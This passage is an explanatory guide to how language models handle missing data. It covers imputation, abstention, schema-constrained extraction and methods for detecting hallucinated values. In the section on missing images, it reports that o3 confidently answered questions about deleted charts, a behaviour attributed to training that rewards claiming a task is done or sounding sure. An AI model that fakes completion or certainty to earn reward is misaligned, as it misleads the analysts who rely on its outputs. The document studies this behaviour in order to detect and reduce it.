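MICE is the better default for most analyses of numeric tables and surveys. In the survey study, it was at least as reliable as the best language model and varied less between topics. It also doesn't depend on a language model's training data. The statistical methods took 1 to 7 seconds per question, mostly on a laptop, while gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples took about 15 minutes on specialised processors. But MICE needs enough rows to fit its models. Näf suggests a simple parametric version for tables with fewer than about 200 rows. The original district table has only three known rates, which is too few for any version to estimate Dunley's rate with any confidence.

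A language model has an advantage when important information is outside the table. It may have learned from its training text that a district with a single clinic often struggles to keep vaccines cold, even if no column records refrigeration. Its lead on public tables was also large when values were missing not at random, where methods that learn only from the visible cells perform worst. Some of that lead may come from recall of memorised data, but GPT-4's results on ACS Income show that knowledge of what columns mean can help with unmemorised data too. Models newer than those in either study may use that knowledge better. Holtdirk and colleagues tested only open models with up to 120 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

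Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using this outside knowledge to test how much a conclusion depends on the missing-at-random assumption. For example, an analyst could impute the district rates with MICE and then ask a model how much lower the rates of non-reporting districts could plausibly be. If the answer is 5 to 20 points, the analyst can lower the imputed rates by 5, 10 and 20 points and repeat the analysis each time. If the link between clinics and vaccination remains each time, the conclusion depends little on the blanks. If it disappears at 10 points, the analyst needs real figures from some of the missing districts, because neither MICE nor the model can establish which adjustment is right.

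## When the supplied document does not contain the answer

An analyst who asks a model to extract a value from a document usually assumes the document contains it, whereas one who imputes a blank cell knows the value is missing and wants an estimate. For example, someone who sends a model several hundred district health reports and asks for the vaccination rate in each expects every report to contain one. If one report omits the rate, the analyst learns of the gap only if the model returns a blank.

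### Answers with and without sufficient context

Joren and colleagues measured how often models from 2024 left an answer blank when the supplied document did not contain it. To do this, they had to identify which contexts were sufficient, meaning that the text settles the answer.

People can't check this for thousands of documents, so the researchers had a model do it. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions that the answer depends on, answer each one, and then label the context sufficient or insufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Searching the text for the right answer matched the human labels in 81% of cases, and that method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

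A 7% error rate produces a larger share of false alarms when gaps are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports lack the vaccination rate, and the model misjudges 7% of each kind of report. It flags 93 of the 100 incomplete reports but also 63 of the 900 complete ones, so about four in ten flags are false alarms. Flagging may still be worthwhile, since a person then has to read 156 reports instead of 1,000.

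Joren and colleagues then gave the 115 questions to five models and sorted the results by the human labels.

| | Sufficient: right | abstained | wrong | Insufficient: right | abstained | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
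| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions that the context didn't answer, but the answers they did give were poor. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 of those 52 questions and got five right. When the context was sufficient, it answered 62 of 63 and got 53 right. With so few questions, each rate could easily be off by ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The instructions also matter, as Mohammadi's one-sentence prompt showed.

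Supplying documents also made models more likely to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 19% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Joren and colleagues suspect that any material on the topic raises a model's confidence. Some of the fall in abstention is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions, but the totals don't show how much of it came from overconfidence.

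### Right answers from thin context

On three public question sets, the larger models did much better on questions without sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered between 33% and 61% of them correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to stored knowledge, although some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents.

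They read through the remaining cases to find out why. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. In others, the documents supplied one fact and the model supplied the next from its training. For example, a passage named the actresses in a film, and the model identified which of them had played a certain role on television. Sometimes the question was ambiguous and the model happened to pick the intended reading. A few cases were mistakes by the model that judged whether the documents were sufficient or by the one that graded the answers.

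Lucky guesses can lead an analyst who checks a column against the true values to undercount the invented ones. If a model guesses at random whether each clinic has a refrigerator, about half of its guesses will be right, and the check will catch only the other half. This is less of a problem with vaccination rates, because a guessed rate is rarely correct.

Joren and colleagues advise against discarding every answer based on insufficient context, because many of those answers were correct. They prefer to combine the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence. This approach suits question answering better than filling a column that should hold only what each district reported.

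They also tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with documents, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. The model then abstained less often than before. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, its abstention rate fell from 9% to 2% and its rate of wrong answers rose from 44% to 57%.

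This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, whose relabelled examples did teach a model to abstain. The training data may explain the difference. About 56% of the HotPotQA questions available for training had insufficient context, or roughly 1,120 of the 2,000. If only 400 of those had their answers changed to "I don't know", about 720 kept an answer that the documents didn't support, so most of the insufficient-context examples trained the model to answer anyway.

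### Missing images

In the extreme case, the input is missing entirely because a chart failed to upload or a program sent a request without its attachment. OpenAI tested this by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

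OpenAI attributes such behaviour to training. A reasoning model may learn to claim that it has completed a task, or to sound sure of an uncertain answer, because doing so earns reward. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in right-or-wrong grading. The fall from 86.7% to 9% shows that developers can greatly reduce the problem, at least when the input is obviously missing.

Both o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and GPT-5's rate of 9% is still too high for unattended work. If 40 of 2,000 charts failed to upload, a model with o3's rate would return about 35 invented readings and one with GPT-5's rate about four. A program can prevent nearly all of these errors by checking that each file exists and isn't empty before it sends the request. It is harder to detect that a report has arrived intact but omits one figure.

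### A clinic note with no temperature

To extract data into a table, an analyst first writes a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. A program sends the schema and the source text to the model. The model writes a record, usually in JSON, a text format that puts each value beside its field name. Another program, the validator, then compares the record with the schema.

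Suppose a nurse writes this note: "14 March 2025. Girl, 16 months, 9.4 kg. Measles vaccine, left arm." An analyst wants the date, age, weight, vaccine and body temperature, but the nurse didn't record a temperature. The right entry for temperature is null, JSON's empty value.

The analyst's definition of the field determines whether the validator accepts that entry. A required field must appear in every record, while an optional one may be left out. A nullable field may hold either null or a number. The table shows how the validator handles three possible outputs.

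| Output for temperature | Required number | Optional number | Required, nullable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| null | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| field left out | rejects | accepts | rejects |

When the field requires a number, the validator rejects both honest outputs and accepts the invented one. It can't distinguish a measured 36.8 from an invented 36.8 without access to the nurse's note. Adding a permitted range of 34 to 42 degrees would catch a misplaced decimal point, but a model's guess is nearly always a typical value, well inside that range.

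Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing, a method known as constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ_{j allowed} p(j).

Suppose a document gives no temperature, and when the model reaches the temperature field, null has a probability of 0.70, 36 has 0.12, 37 has 0.10, and all other numbers together have 0.08. Without constraints, greedy decoding correctly writes null. If the schema requires a number, the program excludes null and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.30. The probability of 36 rises to 0.40, so the model writes 36 and continues with a decimal, producing a hallucinated value in a field it would otherwise have left blank.

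Automatic retries can have the same effect. If the validator rejects null and the program sends the error message back to the model, the message amounts to a request for a number. The retries in the imputation study by Mangussi and colleagues had this flaw.

Required text fields do less harm, because the model can write "not recorded" in them. Fields for numbers, dates and fixed lists have no option for a missing value unless the analyst adds one. Without one, a model may enter a placeholder such as 0 or 1 January 1900, which can be included in an average unnoticed.

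For most tables, a required field that allows null is the best choice. Every record then has an entry for every field, so a missing field indicates a fault in the output, such as a record that breaks off early. Allowing null lets the model report that a value is absent, but the schema still accepts the invented 36.8. The prompt should therefore also tell the model to write null when the text doesn't give the value, and something other than the schema has to check the numbers.

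### Omission and invention in long documents

Benchmarks for extraction seldom separate omitted values from invented ones. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) does so by giving each field one of three states. A field is present if it holds a value, null if the record explicitly marks it as empty, and missing if it doesn't appear at all. The benchmark counts an omission when the correct record has a value and the model's record lacks the field, and a hallucination when the correct record has null and the model supplies a value.

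A wrong value for something the document does contain counts as an accuracy error, even if the model invented it. For example, if Corran's rate is on page 90 but the model overlooks it and writes a typical 84%, the result is scored the same way as a misread digit.

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on a benchmark of 35 PDF documents. The documents include company accounts, loan agreements and research papers, and people extracted 12,867 values from them by hand. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced a valid record, and only 4.6% of all fields passed.

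That last figure is a poor measure of how often models invent values. One schema for company accounts has 369 fields and makes up 84% of the total, and no model produced a valid record for it. Without those accounts, the pass rate is 28%. In most of the failures, the model returned nothing, put a comma in the wrong place, or couldn't accept a PDF of more than 100 pages. An analyst would notice these failures at once, and a program could repair the commas.

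The valid records are more worrying, because an analyst would probably use them. Only 72.9% of their fields passed, even though they came mostly from the easier documents. Ferguson and colleagues don't report how many failures were omissions and how many were hallucinations. In their prompt, they told the models to extract "all the required information" and return only JSON, but gave no instructions for information missing from the document.

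They repeated the experiment with each provider's constrained decoding. The share of valid records fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers' systems rejected complicated schemas. All three rejected the résumé schema, for example. The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on loan agreements fell from 87% to 70%, but GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6% to 51%.

Ferguson and colleagues point out that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field or write null, whereas constrained decoding makes it produce every mandatory field. They offer this as a reason for broken output. The same mechanism would produce the invented temperature in the clinic example, but they didn't count invented values, so we can't tell from their results how often that happens.

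### Valid records with wrong values

Most models usually produce valid records when the schemas are smaller. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text passages, 209 scanned or complex pages and 115 meeting recordings. The table gives the most accurate model for each type of source.

| Source | Most accurate model | Valid records | Values exactly right | With partial credit |
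|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97% | 83% | 88% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67% | 84% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 46% |

The labels "images" and "audio" are slightly misleading, since every model received a transcript. The lower scores therefore come from long, untidy text and not from difficulty processing images or sound. The scoring is also strict. A model gets no credit for a value if it writes "United States" where the answer key has "American", or if it lists the right items in a different order. Partial credit for shared words recovers much of the loss on images, but it still penalises a different order, which may account for some of the low score on audio.

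Validity is a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.4 produced a valid record for 99.97% of the text passages, but only 49% of its records were right in every field. When participants in one meeting discussed customers aged 15 to 35, a model recorded "25 to 35". The entry has the right format and a believable range, so only a comparison with the transcript would reveal the error.

Constrained decoding hardly affected this problem. Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, and the change in the share of exactly right values ranged from −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

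The benchmark supplies the information needed for every answer, so these errors, unlike the invented temperature, were made with sufficient context. A model could do well on the benchmark and still invent a value for every missing field. To learn whether a model does this, an analyst has to test it on documents with missing fields.

### Court rulings in pieces

In an older test of this kind, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) extracted disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine rulings on traffic accidents (*The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*). The rulings were too long for some of the models, so a search program first selected the passages that seemed most relevant.

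On 30 test rulings, the search found the right passages 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the method. The rest of the time, the model received a passage without the value, even though the full ruling contained it. Any system that retrieves pieces of documents can create thin context this way.

Vargas and colleagues gave language models passages that lacked the requested value. LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, usually invented an answer. Fine-tuning improved its result by 48 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version rarely invented values before fine-tuning and improved by only 8 points.

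Of the 1,120 examples in the first training set, 259 had a passage that didn't contain the value the model was supposed to extract. Removing those examples raised accuracy by 9.4 points, even though it left less training data. As with the HotPotQA questions, the removed examples had rewarded the model for supplying an answer without a source.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong extractions from token probabilities. They took the lowest token probability in each answer, expecting an invented figure to contain at least one low-probability token. No threshold separated right answers from wrong ones, because some correct extractions had a very low minimum and some wrong ones had a high minimum.

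This is plausible for court rulings. A ruling may mention several amounts, including some from other cases, and a model can copy the wrong one with high confidence. A correct amount may also contain an improbable token only because the model could have written the amount in another format. The test was small and used models that are now old, so token probabilities may still be useful for other tasks. But the result shows that an analyst should try a threshold on the documents in question before adopting it.

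### Checking each number against the source

The simplest remedy would be to have the model check its own output. Rathore, Ray and Kumar tried this in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), using six models and 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, minerals used as industrial catalysts. After each extraction, they asked the model to look for hallucinations and confirm that every extracted phrase appeared word for word in the sentence.

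The check made little difference to F1, a score that combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values that the model finds. Compared with a plain prompt, the score changed by between −4 and +3 points, and remained between 57% and 65%. F1 also falls when the model misses values or cuts them off in the wrong place, so it might not clearly show a small reduction in invented values.

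An ordinary program can search for a phrase or a number more reliably. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, built such checks into a system that extracts data on solar cells from research papers. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the text of each paper and writes a record for each cell. The system then applies several checks:

- If the record doesn't fit the schema, the program sends the error back to the model and retries up to three times.
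- It converts all quantities to standard units and flags a unit that doesn't suit the quantity, such as volts for a temperature.
- It searches the paper for every extracted number and deletes any that it can't find. An efficiency of 21.3% counts as found if the paper contains 21.3, 21.30, 21% or 0.213, and a voltage of 0.548 V if the paper contains 548 for millivolts.
- It recalculates the efficiency from the other measurements and discards the record if the result differs from the reported efficiency by more than 0.2 percentage points.
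- It discards cells with implausibly high values for this type, namely a voltage of 1.56 V or more or an efficiency of 27.5% or more.

The recalculation uses a physical relationship. Under standard light, the efficiency in percent is

efficiency = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100,

with the current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, the voltage in volts and the fill factor, a measure of how much of the potential power the cell delivers, in percent.

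Suppose a paper describes two cells. The first has a current density of 25.0, a voltage of 1.15 and a fill factor of 80, which gives an efficiency of 23.0%. If the model takes the second cell's voltage, 1.10, the formula gives 22.0%. The number search would accept 1.10 because it is in the paper, but the recalculated efficiency is one percentage point below the reported 23.0%, so the program discards the record.

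Shabih and colleagues tested the extraction on 20 papers describing 101 cells and report that the best models got more than 90% of values right in every broad category of field. These scores were measured before the program deleted anything, so the final database should be more accurate. Human extraction is also an imperfect standard. When 13 specialists annotated papers from this research area, all the annotators agreed in only 13% of cases.

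Accuracy in some fields is below the overall figure. Claude Sonnet 4 got 96% of current densities right but only 79% of the durations of manufacturing steps. Durations are often round numbers, such as 10 minutes, and a 10 probably occurs somewhere in almost any paper. The number search is therefore least effective at catching errors in one of the fields where they are most common.

The efficiency formula holds for 99.6% of the automatically extracted cells, compared with 82.2% of those that people entered in an older database. But the new system discards records that fail the formula, so a high rate is almost guaranteed. The rate shows only that the records are internally consistent, and they can still describe the wrong cell.

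The checks also remove some correct values, because the search deletes any number that the model calculates but the paper doesn't print. Shabih and colleagues designed the system to favour accuracy over completeness, so they accept these losses. In a column of vaccination rates, this preference leaves more blanks and fewer hallucinated values.

An analyst could adapt most of this to district health reports. If Corran's report lists 3,440 vaccinated children out of 4,000, the program can confirm the extracted 86% by division. If the model invents 84% for Dunley and that number isn't in Dunley's report, the search deletes it.

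But if Dunley's report mentions the southern province's average of 71% and the model enters it as Dunley's rate, the search finds the number and the entry passes. The division can't catch the error, because the report doesn't give the number of vaccinated children either. The schema should therefore also require the sentence each figure came from. The program can check that the sentence is in the report, and a person who reads it will see that the 71% describes the whole province.

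## Detecting guesses by asking the model repeatedly

A program can check an extracted figure against its source, but an analyst who asks a model to recall Dunley's vaccination rate, or to estimate it from the other rows, has no source to check the answer against. Token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the variation among repeated answers still give some evidence of guessing. These signals all measure the model's uncertainty, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives confidently every time.

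### Token probability and stated confidence

Some providers return the probability of each token along with the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which researchers usually write as a sum of logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ_i log p(token i | question and earlier tokens).

Every extra token lowers this sum, so long answers look less certain than short ones. The usual correction, length normalisation, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

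Length normalisation can hide a guessed figure. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about Dunley in which the figure 84 has a probability of 0.12 and each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 0.99. Averaging the log probabilities and taking the exponential gives 0.80, which looks confident only because the nine grammatical tokens raise the average. An analyst can avoid this by asking for the figure alone or by reading only that token's probability.

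Another solution is to look at the most uncertain token as well as the average. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean and the maximum of the token entropies, which measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over candidates for the next token. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score did better than any other method that needs just one answer and no access to the model's internals. However, using the maximum could flag correct answers, because some correct extractions from the Argentine court rulings also contained a very improbable token.

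An analyst can get stated confidence from any model by asking for it. A more refined version, P(True), samples several answers, shows them to the model together with its most probable answer, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Conflicts among the sampled answers can affect this score, but the method requires token probabilities.

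### Agreement and entropy

Repeating the question needs only the text of the answers. Let p_k be the share of draws that give answer k. Agreement is the share of the most common answer, max p_k. Response entropy uses all the shares:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

The table shows both measures for ten answers about Dunley's rate.

| Ten answers | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 84% ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
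| 84% nine times, 80% once | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 84% six times, 80% four times | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 84% six times, 80% twice, 78% once, 71% once | 0.6 | 1.09 |
| Ten different figures | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The third and fourth rows have the same agreement because 84% came up six times in both. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 for the 6–4 split, where the model gave only two values. It rises to 1.09 for the 6–2–1–1 split, where the other four answers are spread over three figures and there is no clear alternative to 84%.

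Ten draws give only a rough estimate of the entropy. A model that gives something other than its most common answer a quarter of the time will still produce ten identical answers in about 6% of cases. A low temperature also makes even a guess repeat, so entropies measured at different temperatures aren't comparable.

Entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. Ten answers split evenly between 84% and 85% have the same entropy as ten split evenly between 84% and 40%. For a numeric column, the standard deviation of the answers is often more informative. Van Buuren points out that the combining rules of multiple imputation apply directly to repeated numeric answers.

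### Grouping answers by meaning

With text answers, a program that compares strings counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different, which makes a confident model look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1, and record their probabilities.
2. Put the first answer in a group. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, and add it to a group if each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If it matches no group, start a new one. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another.
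3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c).

If the provider doesn't return probabilities, step 3 can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performed about as well.

The grouping can still separate answers that agree. Asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some draws and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. In a table, "84%" and "84.2%" could cause the same false alarm, so the analyst should specify the number of decimals in the prompt.

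Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, with ties counted as half. Suppose four right answers have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and three wrong ones have 0, 0.67 and 1.09. This gives 12 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 1.09 scores higher than all four right answers. The one at 0.67 scores higher than three and ties with one, and the one at 0 ties with two and scores lower than two. The AUROC is therefore (4 + 3.5 + 1)/12 = 0.71. It doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are, and it can't be used to choose a cut-off.

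Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, without supporting passages, on five sets of questions in trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The result made semantic entropy a standard baseline, but the models date from 2023. The method targets only what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

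### Weaker results on newer models

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested 13 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4. The table shows AUROC for three of the methods on GPT-5.4 and leaves out a dataset with only 30 questions.

| | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token confidence across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
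| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Multi-step Wikipedia questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Summaries of invented financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of the six datasets. The immediate cause was that the sampled answers often all fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset.

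However, some of those answers were not identical. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of checking whether the answers imply each other. Two cheque amounts that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings and can end up in the same group. The graded method uses the same similarities without grouping the answers. Its AUROC on the cheques was 0.77, so the repeated answers must have contained useful differences. For a column of figures, a program that compares the numbers themselves easily avoids this problem.

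The last column of the table comes from a score that adds the average token entropy to the variation in token confidence between repeated answers. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy part was zero. The score therefore measured only how much the model's confidence varied between answers, but it was still the best of the three on four datasets and tied with graded similarity on a fifth.

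Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples to combine the signals. The best classifier in one family came within 0.05 of the top AUROC in 20 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. But no method was best in every combination, and the datasets had at most 200 questions, so the confidence intervals of the leading methods overlapped. The best temperature also varied. For one family of classifiers, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered AUROC on ambiguous questions from 0.70 to 0.46 but raised it on multi-step questions from 0.63 to 0.71. An analyst therefore can't take a method and its settings from someone else's benchmark and expect the same performance.

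### Cutting the passage short

Van Buuren tested whether these signals change when information is missing. He took 400 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, with one question per passage. GPT-4o mini answered each question with the whole passage, with only the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and with no passage. For each question in each condition, he sampled ten answers of one to three words at a temperature of 0.7 and compared them as strings after removing trivial differences.

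As the passages got shorter, accuracy fell and entropy rose in step, but agreement fell much more slowly. The contrast was greatest in a subset of 148 questions for which the passage clearly mattered. Without the passage, accuracy on these questions was 0.05, but agreement was still 0.52. Reading agreement as the chance of being right would therefore have overestimated accuracy about tenfold.

That subset makes entropy look better than it is, because van Buuren selected the questions partly by entropy. A question qualified only if its entropy was at least 0.5 without the passage and at most 0.05 with it, and if the full passage raised accuracy by at least 0.6. The full sample is a fairer test, and entropy's advantage there was modest. With half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variance in accuracy between questions and agreement explained 19%. At the shorter lengths, the figures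 were 24% to 25% for entropy and 20% to 21% for agreement. Even entropy left about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

Van Buuren also proposes a measure of how much a given context helps, the resolution ratio. It is the share of the no-context entropy that the context removes:

ρ = max(0, H₀ − H_C) / H₀,

where H₀ is the entropy without context and H_C the entropy with it. If H₀ is zero, the ratio is zero by definition. Suppose ten answers about Corran's rate split 6–2–1–1 without the health report and 9–1 with it. The ratio is (1.09 − 0.33)/1.09 = 0.70, so the report removed 70% of the uncertainty. In the full sample, the whole passage removed about 80% on average.

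An analyst can calculate this ratio for any field by sending the request with and without the document. A ratio near zero for a field with a high H₀ suggests the document doesn't determine the value. But a high ratio doesn't prove the value is right. If Dunley's report mentions only the province's average of 71% and the model copies it ten times, the entropy falls to zero and the ratio is 1.

The opposite error also occurs. GPT-4o mini consistently expanded "AFC" as a name for the Asian football body when it had no passage, but consistently gave the correct answer, American Football Conference, when given a passage about the Super Bowl. The passage changed every answer, yet the ratio is zero because the entropy was zero both times. To detect such changes, the analyst also needs to compare the answers themselves.

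### Answers that are wrong every time

The AFC question was one of 41 (10% of the sample) that GPT-4o mini answered correctly with the full passage but consistently wrongly without it. It answered another 54 correctly and consistently in both conditions. Among these 95 questions, a unanimous answer without the passage was wrong 43% of the time. The rate for all unanimous answers may differ, because van Buuren put 130 questions that fit none of his patterns in a separate group. Even so, unanimity was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

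Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, using two sets of questions and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

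| | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy is bound to fail on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. These errors have entropy close to zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little, so correct answers can look more doubtful than wrong ones. Token probability and P(True) don't depend on variation in the same way, but they also got worse at detecting these errors.

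Larger models may not solve this. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer as models grew from a few billion to about 70 billion parameters, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. This could be one reason semantic entropy did so much worse on GPT-5.4 than on the models of 2023, although the two studies are hard to compare because they grouped answers differently.

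Many self-consistent errors probably come from false information the model learned. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attributes 48% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on trivia questions to wrong knowledge and 37% to missing knowledge. Repeated sampling is better at detecting errors from missing knowledge, because the model has no learned answer to repeat. Dunley's rate is a case of missing knowledge, so the model's answers should vary at a normal temperature. The obscure attributes of well-known places discussed earlier are more dangerous, because a strong association can make the model give the same wrong figure every time.

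### Changing the wording

Repeating an identical prompt measures only the randomness of sampling. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader protocol for researchers who use models to label business texts. The protocol treats a model like a human coder whose reliability needs testing, and varies the number of prompts, the number of samples per prompt and the number of models. In the paper's demonstrations, changing the definition of a label, the surrounding context, the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

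Rewording a prompt can reveal a guess that repeating the same prompt does not, because a rate the model knows should stay the same across wordings. Suppose an analyst asks for Dunley's rate in three ways, ten times each. The first wording always gives 84%, the second always 78% and the third always 80%. The entropy within each wording is zero, but over all 30 answers it is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The number of requests rises quickly, since three prompts, five samples and four models make 60 for every cell. Answers also vary between prompts for reasons other than guessing. If one prompt is about the share of children vaccinated by their first birthday and another is about the share vaccinated by their second, different answers can both be right. This is a particular risk in labelling, where a vague definition produces disagreement even when the text is clear. All the prompts also draw on the same stored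 knowledge, so an error about Arden will survive any rewording that doesn't supply new information.

A chatbot's answers can also vary over time. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The fact checkers scored answers to 22 questions, partly on whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across wordings, and found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. Ten draws within one minute can't reveal changes from day to day, so it makes sense to spread some of the draws over several days. But an answer may also change because the developer updated the model or a web page changed, and neither means that the first answer was a guess.

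### Asking other models

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used this to score uncertainty. They drew two answers from each of five models by different developers, rather than ten from one small model, and measured how far the first model's answers differed in meaning from those of the whole set. With the same number of answers, this improved average AUROC on all ten of their main datasets, by up to 0.15. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement between models was most useful when a model's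 own answers were consistent. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The method works best when a question has one correct answer, as a table cell usually does.

Results on Colombian law are less encouraging. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. It did beat the average model (75%), so it could still help someone who doesn't know which model is best.

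The 87% and the 9.6% measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas Manrique and colleagues looked only at models that had answered wrongly. Multiple-choice questions also have only three wrong options, so models often pick the same one by chance or because it looks plausible, while two models inventing a vaccination rate have dozens of plausible figures to choose from. Still, several of the hardest Colombian questions were about a document missing from the prompt, and at most one of the 15 models got each of those right.

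A formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, shows how much a second model can help. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is now the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

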